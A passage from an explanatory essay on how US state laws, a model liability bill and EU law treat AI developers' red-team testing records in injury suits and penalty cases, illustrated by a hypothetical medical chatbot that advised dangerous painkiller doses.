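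That exemption is useful only for statements about very large harms. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. A false claim that a chatbot never recommends dangerous painkiller doses would fall under ordinary consumer protection law.

Another California bill, SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer protection in some suits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. It would have gone much further than anything Texas or Colorado enacted, because its protection would have applied against the injured people themselves. Much would depend on what the certificate covered. If it covered only cybersecurity, the certifier might never have examined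 the risk of the dangerous dose that injured the patient.

### Testing as a factor in product defects

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states to adopt. In private injury suits, the bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, settling an issue on which California judges have split. Courts would still apply the state's existing tests for defects but would also have to consider several other factors, including whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence."

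Under the bill, red teamers should have enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. The developer should also test the model in any high-risk area where its use is foreseeable, and test again after a significant change. It should keep records of its methods, its results and any decision to release the model despite known risks.

The bill would give a developer's test record a larger role in California, where good testing may count for nothing under the consumer-expectations test. The bill would require the court to consider that record. But neither good testing nor compliance with regulations and industry standards would be enough by itself to defeat a claim. A developer that followed the state of the art could still lose if its testing fell short of the bill's list.

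Under the bill's strongest rule, developers would have to keep evaluation and red-team results for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce the records for the relevant period, the court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case. At present, a company that doesn't expect a lawsuit can generally delete test logs in the ordinary course of business. The bill would remove much of the advantage of keeping poor records, but if a patient were injured in the seventh year, the developer might already have deleted them.

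The bill might not cover a specialist chatbot, because it excludes models designed and deployed only for one well-defined task in a constrained setting. But if the health chatbot's developer had built it on another company's general-purpose model, the bill would probably cover that company.

### The European Union's two routes

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as CMS explains, requires providers of the largest general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing so that they can identify and reduce that risk. CMS points out that these providers therefore can't protect themselves by keeping no record of the tests. The European Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Passing the tests doesn't make a provider immune from injury claims.

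Injured people will rely mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from December 9, 2026 and will cover products put on the EU market after that date. Software is explicitly a product under the Directive. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A developer therefore can't escape liability by showing that its red team did everything a prudent one would do.

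The record can still decide the case. If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent that kind of harm.
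- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link, or both, despite the disclosure, the court must presume whatever the injured person shows to be likely among them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a patient in Lyon takes a dangerous dose on the advice of a version of the chatbot released in January 2027. The company has a test page like the one from March 3, with five dangerous answers in 500 attempts. If the company refuses to disclose the page, the court presumes a defect. If it discloses the page, the patient can use the five answers as evidence that the chatbot was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The court might also presume a defect because of an obvious malfunction, a rule close to the doctrine Ramakrishnan has proposed for American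 negligence law. Under that doctrine, however, the jury would then consider the company's care.

Skipping the tests that Article 55 requires would breach EU law, but the breach might not help this patient's case. The duty is aimed at systemic risks such as help with weapons and large cyberattacks, so she would struggle to show that it was meant to prevent an overdose of painkillers.

Under the Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it released the product or while it still controlled it, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The defense fails if the company's own testers missed a defect that others could have discovered. A test page showing the same failure, or a published paper describing it, would defeat the defense. Member states can also exclude the defense in some circumstances.

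CMS notes that a company deploying an AI tool under its own trademark can count as the tool's manufacturer even if another company developed it. CMS also warns that a developer may disclaim liability if the deployer connects the model to the deployer's own documents. Such a disclaimer can decide which of the two companies ultimately pays, but under the Directive it can't remove the injured person's claim.

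### Whether federal law will override the states

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban, as Vital and Clark recount. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, but an executive order can't preempt state laws by itself. The White House put forward a legislative proposal in March 2026. According to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, neither Congress nor a court had preempted the state laws as of June.

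A ban like the House's would probably matter little to the injured patient, because ordinary negligence law isn't specific to AI. The ban would block the Texas Act's penalties, so a company would no longer need the testing defense. A broader federal law could matter more, because Congress could bar injury suits against developers that pass certain tests, or replace the state standards with one of its own. A developer that supports preemption because it wants uniform rules therefore has reason to check whether the bill covers common-law claims and what testing it requires in return.

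### Whether statutes should reward testing

The best argument for rewarding testing is that the reward offsets the legal risk of finding failures. In Texas, a company can avoid the penalty by using the same record that proves its violation. A clear rule is also easier for small companies to follow, because the manager of three clinics can read one section of a statute but is unlikely to read a court opinion like *BarChris*.

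Good testing already helps a company somewhat in a negligence case, but the benefit is uncertain and comes years later, after the company has paid its lawyers. A company deciding now whether to hire testers may give more weight to a defense it can count on.

The main objection to such a defense is that it may reward superficial or incomplete testing. "Testing" in the Texas Act could mean three weeks of work by skilled attackers or an hour of one employee typing questions. If legislators want to require more, they need a standard to refer to, and the existing ones don't specify how much testing is enough. A detailed standard could also become the most that the law can require. Once a company had passed the listed tests, it would gain no legal benefit from looking for new kinds of attack, and a court could no longer rule that a whole industry's precautions were inadequate, as Hand did with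 the tug owners.

It also matters who gives up a claim when the law rewards testing. When Texas forgoes a penalty, the state loses some money and perhaps some deterrence. Under a bill like SB 813, the patient with liver damage could lose her compensation because the developer had a certificate, even though she had no say in the arrangement and the certificate did not help her.

Legislators could encourage testing at less expense to victims by offering companies protection only from civil penalties and punitive damages. A company that found a failure, looked for it elsewhere, repaired it and kept the records would avoid both, but would still have to compensate anyone it had carelessly injured. Colorado's "discovers and cures" is a better starting point for such a rule than the Texas wording. Companies would still have some incentive not to look for failures, because compensation for a large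 disaster could ruin them and the test record would help to prove the claim. The model bill's rule on missing records would reduce that incentive further, since having no records would no longer be safe.

### Who can use each rule

| Rule | Who can use it | Against whom | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas testing defense | Developer or deployer | Texas attorney general, under the AI Act only | That it discovered the violation through testing. A court may also require a repair |
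| Texas presumption of care | Developer or deployer | Texas attorney general, under the AI Act only | Nothing, unless the attorney general offers evidence of carelessness |
| Colorado's 2024 testing defense (repealed before use) | Developer or deployer | Colorado attorney general | Discovery through testing, a cure, and compliance with a recognized framework |
| California's SB 53, exemption for reasonable statements | Developer of an advanced model | California attorney general | That it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable |
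| California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Certified developer | Injured people, in some suits | That it was certified |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Injured person | Developers, distributors and deployers | A defect that caused the harm, with poor testing or missing records as evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | European Commission | Providers of the largest models | That the provider failed to carry out or document the required tests |
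| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured person | Manufacturer, including a company that sells the tool under its own name | Damage, defect and causation, with presumptions that may help on the last two |
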